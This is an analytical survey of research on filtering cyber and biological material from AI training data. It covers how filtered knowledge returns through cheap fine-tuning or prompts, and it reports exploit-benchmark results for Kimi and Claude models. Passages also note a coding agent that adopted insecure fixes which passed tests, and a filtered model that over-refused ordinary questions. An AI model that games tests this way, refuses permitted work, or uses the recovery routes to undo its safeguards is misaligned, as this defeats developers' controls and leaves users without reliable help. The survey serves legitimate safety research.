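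To download the dataset, an applicant must give an institutional email address and affiliation, promise lawful academic or defensive use, and wait a day or two for review. Applications from personal email accounts are rejected. This process screens readers by their purpose instead of screening the documents, which makes some sense for dual-use text. But an email address is weak evidence of intent, and the documents came from the public web, so the restriction mostly means that people without access have to find and sort them themselves.

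SecureBERT 2.0's architecture limits misuse more than the choice of training text does. Aghaei and colleagues trained it on 13.6 billion tokens of text and 53 million tokens of code, including material on exploitation. It is an encoder, which turns text into numerical representations and fills in missing words, and people use it to search threat reports or flag vulnerable code. It can't hold a conversation or write an exploit on request, so the case for excluding attack material from its training data is much weaker than for a chatbot.

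Ovadia and colleagues select mainly by source. Their starting collection includes vulnerability records, defensive guidance from organizations such as the US standards agency NIST, and Atomic Red Team, a library of small tests that imitate attackers' techniques so that defenders can check their alarms. Some of these tests are highly operational, but the library they come from makes their purpose clear. Selecting by source could also keep a proof of concept published by a software maker while excluding a copy posted on a criminal forum. However, experts have to vet the sources, so the method suits a compact collection better than a web crawl. It would also miss good work by unknown researchers.

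After choosing the sources, the team no longer considers purpose when selecting text. A language model grades each piece of derived training text from 1 to 10 on six qualities, such as factuality and logical coherence, none of which concerns harm. The team drops anything with an overall grade below 8. In *Feyospace-v1*, Li, W and colleagues (2026) apply an even more practical test to their training examples for security agents. They keep the 164,269 that passed execution checks and an audit of the evidence, and promise to release them all.

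### Does secure coding require offensive knowledge?

The case for exclusion depends on whether a model can lose its knowledge of attacks and still write safe software. ShayBenMoshe, a mathematician with a background in cybersecurity research, argued that it can in *On excluding dangerous information from training*, posted on the forum LessWrong in about 2023. He proposed that developers of the most capable models leave out known vulnerabilities, exploits, exploitation techniques and hacking tools. He expected that a small classifier could easily find such text and that removing it would do little damage to other abilities, because the subject is narrow and self-contained. He said the proposal would not eliminate all risks from near-term models or do much about superintelligence.

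One reader of the post objected that a model without security knowledge will write insecure code, that people in a hurry will put that code on the internet without review, and that criminals will take over the machines that run it. ShayBenMoshe replied that programmers and attackers need different knowledge. A programmer has to know the common flaws, many of which are ordinary bugs, and how to avoid them, but rarely needs the techniques that turn a flaw into a working attack or the details of a particular flaw that someone found last year.

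The reply is plausible, but it changes the proposal. The original post listed whole classes of vulnerabilities among the things to exclude. A filter built from that list would remove knowledge of common vulnerabilities, which, according to the reply, should probably be kept, at least for models that write code.

The revised proposal also makes the filter much harder to build. Topic classifiers can easily find security text, but this filter must keep explanations of a flaw and remove instructions for exploiting it. That requires judging operational detail, and when pairs of experts did so on the four-level scale in *CyberDualEval*, they chose the same level only about half the time. Many documents also contain both kinds of text. An advisory may explain the programming mistake in one paragraph and demonstrate the attack in the next, so a developer would have to cut passages instead of whole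 pages.

Records of particular flaws seem to matter for defenders in general. Kassianik and colleagues gave models descriptions of specific vulnerabilities and asked them to name the underlying type of weakness. Foundation-Sec-8B got 72.0% right, against 63.0% for Llama 3.1-8B, the general model it was built from. Its training data contained much besides vulnerability records, and classifying a flaw is different from avoiding one in new code. But analysts classify flaws every day, and a model that had never seen such records would probably do it worse.

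Nobody in this debate reports a direct test of the premise, which would involve training two otherwise identical models, one without exploit material, and comparing how often each writes vulnerable code. ShayBenMoshe suggested Meta's CyberSecEval benchmark as a starting point for measuring this, though he hadn't checked its quality. In tests by the security company Gray Swan, Beam made 44 attempts and in 6 of them adopted an insecure fix that passed the software's tests. This is only a hint about whether more knowledge of attacks would have helped, because there was no second Beam for comparison and a model may take a shortcut even when it can identify it as unsafe.

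### Do defenders need models that can attack?

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) take the opposing view in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*. They reason that sophisticated exploits take skilled labour, so attackers have either concentrated on valuable targets or used generic tools against many. AI agents could tailor attacks to thousands of systems cheaply, and an attacker who pays almost nothing per attempt can profit even if most attempts fail. Defenders would then need agents that attack local copies of their own systems to predict which flaws criminals will exploit and how.

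Zhuo and colleagues expect little from filtering training data. They argue that many attacks come from general reasoning about software, which a model retains even if a developer removes every exploit from its training data. An agent can also look up missing information while it works. The developer would have to filter everything, because an attacker needs to succeed only occasionally.

Beam's results fit the first of these arguments. Its developer, Reflection, says it excluded exploit corpora and malware, yet Beam solved a fair number of challenges whose solutions had never been public. In a separate evaluation, Irregular measured average success rates of 43–60% across categories of short tasks, though Beam completed none of the long, multi-stage scenarios. Beam was still capable of routine exploitation, but because the amount of material removed is unknown, the results can't show how much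 more a thorough exclusion would have reduced that ability.

The argument that models can look up excluded material has better support. ShayBenMoshe had expected models to be dangerous for other reasons before they could learn such material from the internet, but agents now search the web routinely. In *CyberDualEval*, a working proof of concept helped one model write far more successful exploits. But this result is in tension with the claim that attack ability comes mainly from reasoning. If one good example helps that much, exploit text is valuable to an attacker, and a model that has to find it first is at some disadvantage, especially when the flaw is obscure or the network is closed.

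Attackers can also use someone else's model. Retraining one has turned out to take fairly few resources, at least for adding security knowledge, though ShayBenMoshe thought it would demand significant know-how, money and time. Ovadia and colleagues ran all their training on a single server with eight GPUs. Cisco has released Foundation-Sec-8B publicly, and other groups publish "uncensored" models for offensive work. Zhuo and colleagues add that a small amount of fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training. When one developer excludes security material from its training data, it therefore protects mainly against people who use its model unmodified.

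None of this shows that attack material makes models better at defence, which is the premise that matters most when choosing training data. The security models did improve on defensive tests, and MiST's two versions gained an average of 13.1 and 8.6 percentage points over the general models they started from. But Ovadia and colleagues compared stages and styles of training and didn't measure what the attack material contributed, so the gains could come entirely from the standards, advisories and vulnerability records.

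A comparison by Kassianik and colleagues counts slightly against the premise that training on offensive material improves defensive knowledge. They tested WhiteRabbitNeo-V2, a version of Llama 3.1 tuned for offensive security. On the weakness-naming task, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 63.1%, against 63.0% for the original Llama. On multiple-choice questions about threat intelligence, it scored 62.9% against 62.3%. Both differences are well within the variation between runs. Foundation-Sec-8B, which was trained on a broad security corpus, scored 72.0% and 66.2%. Offensive tuning seems to have added almost nothing to this kind of defensive knowledge. However, the tests measure recall of facts and classifications, while Zhuo and colleagues want models that can predict attacks on a real system, an ability that multiple-choice tests hardly measure.

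The two proposals are more similar than their titles suggest. ShayBenMoshe would let penetration testers, scientists and militaries train their own narrow models. Zhuo and colleagues would confine offensive agents to audited cyber ranges, which are closed practice networks, and pass the findings on to agents that can only defend. Both would put attack skills in specialised models with restricted access. Neither gives a developer a reason to add exploit collections to the training data of a general model that anyone can download.

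They differ over whether restrictions can hold, and Zhuo and colleagues partly weaken the case for their own plan. They warn that even gated models can leak, or that outsiders can copy or rebuild them, and the same risks would apply to an offensive agent in an audited range. A leaked hacking agent would also be more useful to a criminal than a leaked general model. Their plan still makes sense if attackers will soon have comparable agents, because a leak would then add little. If attackers are still well behind, training the agent creates much of the danger it is meant to prepare defenders for.

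## Pretraining experiments that remove a dangerous subject

Controlled experiments can provide the comparison that was missing for Beam. Researchers train two models from scratch in the same way, except that they remove a dangerous subject from one model's training text. They then compare the models' performance on knowledge tests.

Pretraining experiments that remove a dangerous subject are expensive, so there are few of them and most use small models. Researchers also tend to study a proxy domain, a safer subject that stands in for the dangerous one, because they can publish more of the work and because small models know too little about weapons for filtering to make a visible difference. Almost all of the experiments concern biology or medicine, and all of them filter by topic regardless of purpose, so they remove vaccine research along with text written to help someone poison people.

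### What the models lost

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, some with text related to biological threats and some without. Their filter starts with a list of about 6,000 terms, which a language model had extracted from 24,453 scientific papers on the subject. Documents containing fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the pretraining documents, pass without further checks. A small classifier can then score the rest and remove those above a threshold. Because looking up words takes little computation, the whole process used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

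The team filtered the first 500 billion tokens with the word list alone, removing every document it caught, or 8.4% of the total. The models differed in how the last 50 billion tokens, the mid-training stage, were filtered. The "strong" filter again used only the word list and removed 9.4% of documents at this stage. The "weak" filter also ran the classifier on the documents the word list caught, and removed only 5.0% of the total because the classifier classified nearly half of them as harmless.

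To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a four-option multiple-choice test of biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. Anyone who always picks the longest answer scores 46%, so the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately, so it can't compare them.

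The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Scores on general knowledge and common sense barely changed. *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account by EleutherAI, the nonprofit that led the work, mentions a slight drop in general knowledge with the strong filter. It concludes that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much.

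That conclusion may not apply to security writing, because losing a few irreplaceable analyses of software flaws would barely change scores on general tests.

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that filtering lowered a model's accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, and they describe this as a 33% relative reduction. The two descriptions sound very different, but both are correct. The questions have four options, so a model that knows nothing scores 25%. Only the part above 25% reflects knowledge:

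- without the filter, 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points
- with the filter, 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points

Dividing 5.8 by 8.7 gives 0.67, so the filtered model kept about two thirds of the measured knowledge and lost a third.

The baseline is so close to chance that small errors in accuracy can noticeably change the estimated reduction. Each accuracy has a margin of 0.4 points, so at the extremes of both margins the reduction could be anywhere from about 25% to 41%. Chen and colleagues also report this figure for one of several thresholds they tried, which may slightly overstate the method's benefit. At that threshold, they found no significant drop in general knowledge, code, prose or ordinary science. When they filtered more aggressively, performance fell most in ordinary chemistry and biology, the harmless subjects closest to the one they were removing.

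### Removing words instead of documents

A filter that removes whole documents also removes the harmless text around a dangerous passage. For example, if 150 words of a 1,000-word advisory describe an attack, removing the advisory also removes 850 useful words.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried removing individual tokens instead. They chose medicine as the subject to remove and biology as the neighbouring subject to keep, and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In one version, the medical words stay in the text, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them.

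One of Rathi and Radford's sample documents is about growing vegetables in water, and mentions in passing that this lowers the risk of *E. coli* and salmonella. A token filter can remove the few words about disease and leave the gardening. But it has to judge each word in context, since "virus", as they point out, may belong to virology or to computer security. They used a classifier that processes the text in both directions, so it can use the words on either side.

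Researchers compared the two approaches by removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens from the training text of 521-million-parameter models. When both approaches reduced medical knowledge by the same amount, token filtering preserved more knowledge of biology.

The difference grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the compute to predict medical text as well as the token-filtered model, and about 1/30 to match the document-filtered model. Because the filters directly interfere with predicting medical text, Rathi and Radford also tested their largest models on medical exam questions. Both kinds of filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams, where they had little room to fall further. In open-ended answers to health questions, the token-filtered model did clearly worse, giving replies such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".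 Its scores fell slightly in biology and held up in subjects far from medicine.

Rathi and Radford's filtering method is the closest published one to what ShayBenMoshe's revised proposal would need for security writing, which is to keep the explanation of a flaw and cut the instructions for exploiting it. Medicine is much easier to filter because medical words look different from the words around them, whereas an explanation of a flaw and an exploit for it share most of their vocabulary. Rathi and Radford say that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information, where a developer mostly cares about what the model does with its knowledge.

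### When the classifier is wrong

Chen and colleagues compared six ways of finding dangerous documents, from matching a list of names to asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a large and expensive model. They had no labelled test documents, so they used Claude to write one set answering harmless science questions and another answering weapons-related questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest F1 score, 0.96, followed by a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples, with 0.94.

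Running the large model over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the team tried the small model alone and then with the large one as a second step. The small model alone worked well. With the second step, filtering didn't reduce weapons knowledge and seemed to raise it slightly.

Chen and colleagues suggest that real web pages differ from the synthetic documents in their test, and that a written instruction captures harm less well than labelled examples do. Either explanation would be a problem for a purpose filter, since people have so far mostly tried to define harmful intent in a prompt. A high F1 score on invented malware and advisories would be very weak evidence that the filter works on real web pages.

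Rathi and Radford measured the effect of labeling errors more directly by flipping some of their classifier's labels at random. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective when the classifier was accurate, but further errors mattered less when it was already poor. They found that a developer can compensate for a weak classifier by lowering its threshold so that it removes nearly all of the medical text, along with a lot of harmless text. A large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from what remains, although it performs somewhat worse on every subject.

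This remedy is better suited to subjects where more text can be discarded than in security. The errors in this test were also random, whereas a real filter's errors can cluster. If a filter consistently misses one type of attack, a model can still learn that type thoroughly.

Classification mistakes do more harm if the developer also trains the model against the removed text. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical 20% of the corpus, then used the top quarter of the removed documents at regular intervals to make the model worse at predicting medicine. A dangerous document that the classifier misses stays in ordinary training, and a harmless one that it wrongly removes is lost. If the harmless document also ranks near the top, training pushes the model away from its content. Glarou and Jaggi therefore set a stricter standard for the text they train against than for the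 text they merely leave out. They did not test how different selections or classifiers would change the result.

### How easily the knowledge comes back

Developers of open-weight models need to know how long a gap in a model's knowledge will last if somebody trains it further. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the biothreat papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models improved but stayed below the unfiltered one. The models protected by circuit breaking regained their knowledge after a small amount of this training, and even after training on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which had no effect on the filtered models.

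O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps isn't much, because someone who can run 100 steps can usually run thousands. They expect suitable training text to be harder to get, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing for one such fine-tuning run costs about $50, for an attacker who already has the papers. EleutherAI reports that the filtered models were still noticeably worse after fine-tuning, so a full recovery may cost more.

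Maiwald and colleagues, many of them at the UK AI Security Institute, then tested a case in which the removed data is publicly available. A protein language model learns from sequences of amino acids much as a chatbot learns from sentences, and biologists use it to make predictions, such as how a mutation will affect a protein. The team removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, and the widest removed all viral proteins and anything closely resembling them.

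Removing all viral proteins from the training data made the 3-billion-parameter model worse at predicting the effects of viral mutations, lowering the average correlation with laboratory measurements by 0.124. Its predictions for other proteins stayed about the same. The effect was greater in larger models. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral mutations rose by 0.196 without filtering but only 0.071 with it, while the correlation for non-viral mutations rose by about 0.23 in both cases. Most of the loss came from the retrovirus family, which the unfiltered models predicted best.

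Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost ability. Even for the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on a single H100, a chip common in AI data centres, and cost $47 to $79. The study is limited because the team trained each model only once, used a single design, and didn't count the cost of collecting the sequences. Still, the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason they can release a model's weights, and this is a weak reason when the filtering can be undone for under $80.

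| Study | Subject removed | Largest model | What it took to restore the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biothreat-related text | 6.9 billion parameters | Still below the unfiltered model after about 300 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 3 billion | At most about $80 of computing |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine, by token | 1.8 billion | 13 times as many tokens as a leading unlearning method |
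| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine, by document | 1 billion | 0.1 million tokens, or 2.1 million if also trained against the subject |

The figures of 0.1 million and 300 million tokens are hard to compare because the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when the model could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model could. A model can probably pick up the phrasing of medical papers long before it learns enough facts to pass a test. The attacked models also differ in size, and a 1-billion-parameter model has less to recover.

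Exploit code is more like the protein data than the biothreat papers, because public repositories already hold large amounts of it. Teams such as Kassianik and colleagues have also published their methods for collecting security text. An attacker trying to restore what a filter removed could therefore get most of the material for free.

An attacker may be able to supply the missing information in the prompt instead of training the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats from the summaries of scientific papers, and asked each one with and without the summary in the prompt. The filtered models scored close to chance without the summary, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when they had it. Circuit breaking blocked this attack, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with a prompt that supplied the information.

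The test favors the attacker, because each prompt contains exactly the right passage. O'Brien and colleagues also argue that a person who can find the passage could simply read it. That argument is weaker for software, because an agent that finds a proof of concept online can adapt and run it, which takes far more skill than reading. The gains from working examples in *CyberDualEval* suggest how much this can help an attacker.

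This weakness can also be useful. A company that runs its own model could filter the dangerous subject out of the training data and give trusted users a version connected to a reference library on that subject. A hospital laboratory, or by extension a penetration-testing firm, could then have the knowledge without the company putting it into every copy of the model.

### Whole domains and simple propensities

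Drawing on this research, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that filtering gives more durable protection when it removes an entire domain of science or engineering, and works less well against very narrow scientific topics or simple propensities such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar judgement, as did O'Brien and Casper in their earlier experiment. The three judgements are not independent, because that experiment supplies much of the evidence.

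The proposed explanation is that knowledge comes from fewer documents than propensities do. A model can learn a specific laboratory technique only from the few documents that describe it, which a filter can remove, but it can learn to be rude or obliging from almost any text. Experiments on harmful and toxic text, including Safety Pretraining, fit this account, because some of the filtered models were easier to talk into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones.

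The contrast between filtering a domain and filtering a propensity is plausible but not clear-cut. Filtering does change propensities to some extent. When Longpre and colleagues removed toxic pages, their models wrote less toxic text. Such changes don't seem durable, but domain filtering isn't fully durable either, as the protein models show. Casper and colleagues also mention a test in which filtering had little effect on gpt-oss, even though OpenAI had removed a technical subject. Nobody has filtered a domain and a propensity out of the same corpus and attacked both models in the same way. Most domain studies test what a model knows, while most propensity studies test how it behaves under pressure, so part of the difference may come from the tests.

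Removing a domain can affect behaviour. Rathi and Radford trained their medical models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The token-filtered model, which was trained with medical words replaced by placeholders, refused about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing more of the others. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. They think the token-filtered model refuses well because it can tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, but it was poor at telling one branch of medicine from another. A model that had learned to refuse security questions this way might struggle to refuse attackers' questions while still answering defenders' questions.

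How easily a model recovers a narrow topic removed from its training data may depend on how closely the remaining data resembles what was removed. This would reconcile two studies of biological models that seem to disagree. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that genome models could quickly recover excluded knowledge in some cases, such as when they generalised between species of the same genus. Maiwald and colleagues found that their narrower filters mostly affected only the virus families they had removed, and that the models did not readily compensate by generalising from other families. Species in one genus are closely related, while virus families can have very little in common.

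Research on images supports the same conclusion. *No Safe Dose* (2026) describes image generators trained from scratch on collections with every flagged unsafe image removed. They still produced some unsafe images, at a rate of 23.1% in one version trained on filtered web photographs. Fine-tuning on only safe images raised the rate. The filter may have missed some unsafe images, though the rate did not fall to zero when the researchers used stricter definitions. It seems more likely that the models assembled unsafe pictures from harmless parts.

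### Where exploitation skill would fall

Casper and colleagues name offensive hacking as an open question because it is so closely tied to defensive security. The distinction between domains and propensities doesn't settle the question, because hacking combines knowledge, skill and willingness to attack. Filtering is good at removing specific knowledge, such as the details of a flaw found last year. Willingness to attack somebody's server is a propensity. The skill of reading a program, noticing what its author overlooked and working out the consequences falls between the two, and much of it is ordinary programming.

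If closeness to the remaining text determines what a model can recover, this skill should be hard to remove, as Zhuo and colleagues expect. The protein study suggests a parallel, in which permitted data partly made up for the data that had been filtered out. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter had allowed. Its correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the original gap to the unfiltered model. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so a gap remained.

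A broader filter would face the problem that Chen and colleagues had with ordinary chemistry and biology, but here the harmless related subject would be programming. Programming is among the most valuable things a language model can do, so losing some of it would be much worse for a developer than losing some textbook chemistry.

Other evidence, however, suggests that exploitation needs something that general coding practice doesn't supply. Li and colleagues compared related models and found that extra training on coding did not reliably make them better at capture-the-flag challenges. Some improved clearly and others became substantially worse, depending on whether the training examples taught the security reasoning that the challenges require. When the team fine-tuned one model on exploit development, its coverage of the abilities in a demanding exploitation benchmark rose from 13.0% to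 19.1%, though it still did not gain full control of the target. But these experiments added material late in training, and a model that benefits from exploit examples might also have learned exploitation without them.

Only one of the controlled pretraining studies removed any security text. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models on web pages, code and scientific papers, plus four specialist subjects that they could include or leave out: virology, nuclear physics, cybersecurity and Lisp, an uncommon programming language. They mainly wanted to test a cheaper alternative to training many filtered models, in which each specialist subject sits in a small removable part of one network. A company could then switch a subject on for trusted users and off for everybody else.

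At 800 million parameters, switching off part of the model worked about as well as filtering the training data, and the rest of the model performed nearly as well as an ordinary one. As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed subjects but stayed small on the others.

For cybersecurity, however, the subject consisted of about 40 million tokens of academic papers. The general training text still contained public code in every language except Lisp, presumably including any exploits people had posted there. Roland and colleagues also measured how well each model predicted text, but did not test whether any model could find or exploit a flaw. A model that predicts security papers poorly may still be good at breaking software, particularly if it was trained on public code.

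## Released models trained with and without offensive-security data

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, trained two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of them without security material, and measured how often each could write a working exploit. Roland and colleagues did not make this comparison. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters as the models O'Brien and colleagues trained, and anyone can download it. Anthropic has also disclosed some details of the cyber training of its Claude models, though without comparing matched versions. Results from commercial models are more realistic than those from small research models, but the developer decides what to remove, what to measure and how much to publish.

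### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of subjects. According to Maier's (2026) summary in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model kept getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws as Moonshot scaled up this training, although nobody had set out to teach it this skill. Moonshot traced the skill to security material mixed into the general mid-training text and to security tasks among the reinforcement-learning exercises. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

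Moonshot curbed the hacking ability of its new Kimi model because it planned to publish the weights. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company as aiming not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot also argued that open models help organisations inspect their own software, especially old systems that get little attention.

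These two aims conflict if the data was removed by topic, as it seems to have been. AsiaOne describes the removed material simply as "cyber-related data", which would include defensive writing. Moonshot's headline comparison measures only attack skill, so it can't show whether the removal also made the model worse at the defensive work the company wants to encourage.

The fullest account of the test, *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* (Antipov, 2026), published on a Russian security site, explains that Moonshot built the tasks from real flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the Node.js programming platform and the Exim mail server. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It must then write an exploit that runs code of its choosing in an isolated environment and retrieves a hidden string. It gets up to three attempts, with no strict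 limit on time or on how much text it generates.

The released model solved 81.0% of the tasks, and the version trained without the removal solved 90.5%. On the same test, the earlier K3 scored 33.3% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

### Why most of the skill survived

The unfiltered K3.1 Pro scored 57.2 points higher than K3, and the released version scored 47.7 points higher than K3. About five sixths of the improvement therefore remained after the security data was removed.

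According to Antipov, Moonshot's explanation is that a model gets better at hacking as it gets better at programming, finding bugs and carrying out long sequences of actions, even after its developers stop training it to hack. This is plausible because writing an exploit takes many of the same steps as ordinary debugging, and Zhuo and colleagues had predicted it.

There is independent evidence that K3.1 Pro improved at this kind of work. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports results from Agent Arena, which ranks models by how they perform in real users' sessions. K3 scored −4.5% and K3.1 Pro scored +7.9% on a measure of how reliably a model runs commands on a computer, where 0 is the average model. An agent that makes fewer mistakes at the command line will probably also finish more exploits.

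General coding is only one possible explanation. K3.1 Pro started from K3, so it presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about security, and more coding practice may have taught it to use that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered their text from the beginning of pretraining. Moonshot's filter may also have missed some material. Antipov writes that the company excluded "part" of the relevant data, and a model can learn much the same thing from a debugging exercise about a memory error as from a security exercise about it. In this comparison, removing labelled security material late in training left most of the skill intact, but we can't tell from it how well a model would exploit software if it had never read about security.

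K3 is also a poor baseline. According to 问舟, Moonshot replaced some of K3's attention layers, the parts of a model that relate words to one another, with a design that needs less computation. K3's successor differs from it in both this change and the extra training, so the 47.7 points can't all be credited to coding practice. The two versions of K3.1 Pro make a much better comparison, since Antipov reports that Moonshot built them to the same recipe.

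### What an in-house test leaves open

Moonshot has not published the tasks, but there may be 21 of them, because all four scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 21: 7 for K3, 17 for the released model, 18 for DeepSeek's model and 19 for the unfiltered model. The test could also have 42 tasks, or some larger number. If it has 21, the entire effect of the removal is the two-task difference between the unfiltered and released models, which could easily be luck. The ten-task difference between K3 and the released model would be hard to explain that way.

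The three attempts matter as well, because they hide part of any difference between two strong models. Suppose, for illustration, that every task is equally hard and that each attempt is independent of the others. A model that succeeds with probability *p* on one attempt then solves a task within three attempts with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)³.

A score of 90.5% corresponds to a single-attempt success rate *p* of about 54%, and a score of 81.0% to about 43%. The released model would therefore succeed about a fifth less often than the unfiltered one on a single attempt, compared with a tenth less often in the published scores. These figures are rough because real tasks vary in difficulty, but removing the data might hinder an attacker who gets one chance more than the published scores suggest.

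The difficulty of Moonshot's tasks is also hard to judge. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested K3 in July on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that K3 earned 32% of the available score but never achieved arbitrary code execution, which means running any code the attacker likes. The strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. K3 solved a third of the tasks on Moonshot's test, which also requires arbitrary code execution, so those tasks are probably easier, perhaps because of the hint. A score of 81% on them might correspond to a much lower score on ExploitBench.

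Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports similar findings on the earlier model, K3. It had its first successes on CyScenarioBench, a private test of long, multi-stage attacks. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on that test. The best closed models were still clearly ahead of K3, mostly because they were more reliable over long operations.

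Outsiders can now run such tests on K3.1 Pro. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. No independent test of the model's ability to exploit software seems to have appeared by early December. Moonshot released only the filtered version, so an outside team could test that model's ability but would need the unfiltered version to check what the filtering achieved.

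Moonshot's claim that the model kept its general coding skill needs the same comparison with the unfiltered version. The released version scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%. It is clearly strong at coding, but its score alone doesn't show whether the unfiltered version was stronger.

The practical benefit of the removal depends on which other models people can download. Moonshot's own results put K3.1 Pro above DeepSeek V4.1 Flash before the removal and slightly below it afterward, so an attacker who wanted the best open model on this test could use DeepSeek's. Someone could also retrain K3.1 Pro on security material, as attackers did with the filtered research models, although its size makes this less convenient. 问舟 puts the full weights at about 5.6 terabytes, far more than a home computer can run.

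### Claude models without deliberate cyber training

Anthropic said that while training Claude Opus 4.7, released earlier in 2026, it experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capability, which means lowering that capability more than others.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for Claude Opus 5, states that the company did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks and attributes whatever skill it has to general improvement. This is a much weaker condition than removing the data. Opus 5 learned from public web text, among other sources, and the web contains plenty of security writing. Moonshot had not deliberately taught its model to hack either, yet it found security material in both its mid-training text and its reinforcement-learning tasks. Opus 5 may be more like the unfiltered Kimi than the released one here.

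Anthropic compared Opus 5 with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and with the stronger Mythos 5. It turned off its safeguards for these tests, so a low score reflects a lack of skill rather than blocked requests.

| Test and measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: full exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147: attempts with at least partial progress | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
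| Firefox 147: full exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench: full exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

The difference between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is the best evidence in these results that hacking skill can grow without deliberate training. On ExploitBench, the number of full exploits rose from 2 for Opus 4.8 to 99 for Opus 5. If Opus 4.8 had no cyber training, general improvement probably accounts for most of the rise, and if it had some, Opus 5 overtook it without such training. Incidental security material, of the kind Moonshot found, could still have contributed.

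### The gap between finding a flaw and exploiting it

Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are almost equally good at finding flaws, but Mythos 5 is much better at turning them into working attacks. Anthropic's internal OSS-Fuzz test, named after a Google project that checks open-source software for bugs, measures both skills. Anthropic gives the model one of about 830 places where a program accepts input, with no hint of where a flaw might be. The model scores 0.2 for crashing the program through a memory error and 1.0 for taking control of what the program does next, with three grades in between.

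Both models caused a crash on about four targets in five. Mythos 5 turned roughly one in 50 of those crashes into a full exploit, and Opus 5 roughly one in 165. Many crashes can probably never become exploits, so the low rates don't mean that the models usually missed exploits that were possible. The numbers of full exploits, 13 for Mythos 5 and 4 for Opus 5, are also small enough that luck could explain some of the difference.

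The numbers are much larger in the Firefox test. Anthropic gives the model crashes that an earlier Claude model found in Firefox 147, and asks it to pick a promising one and build an exploit that copies a secret file. The test leaves out the browser's sandbox and some of its other defences, so a successful exploit would not be enough to attack a real user.

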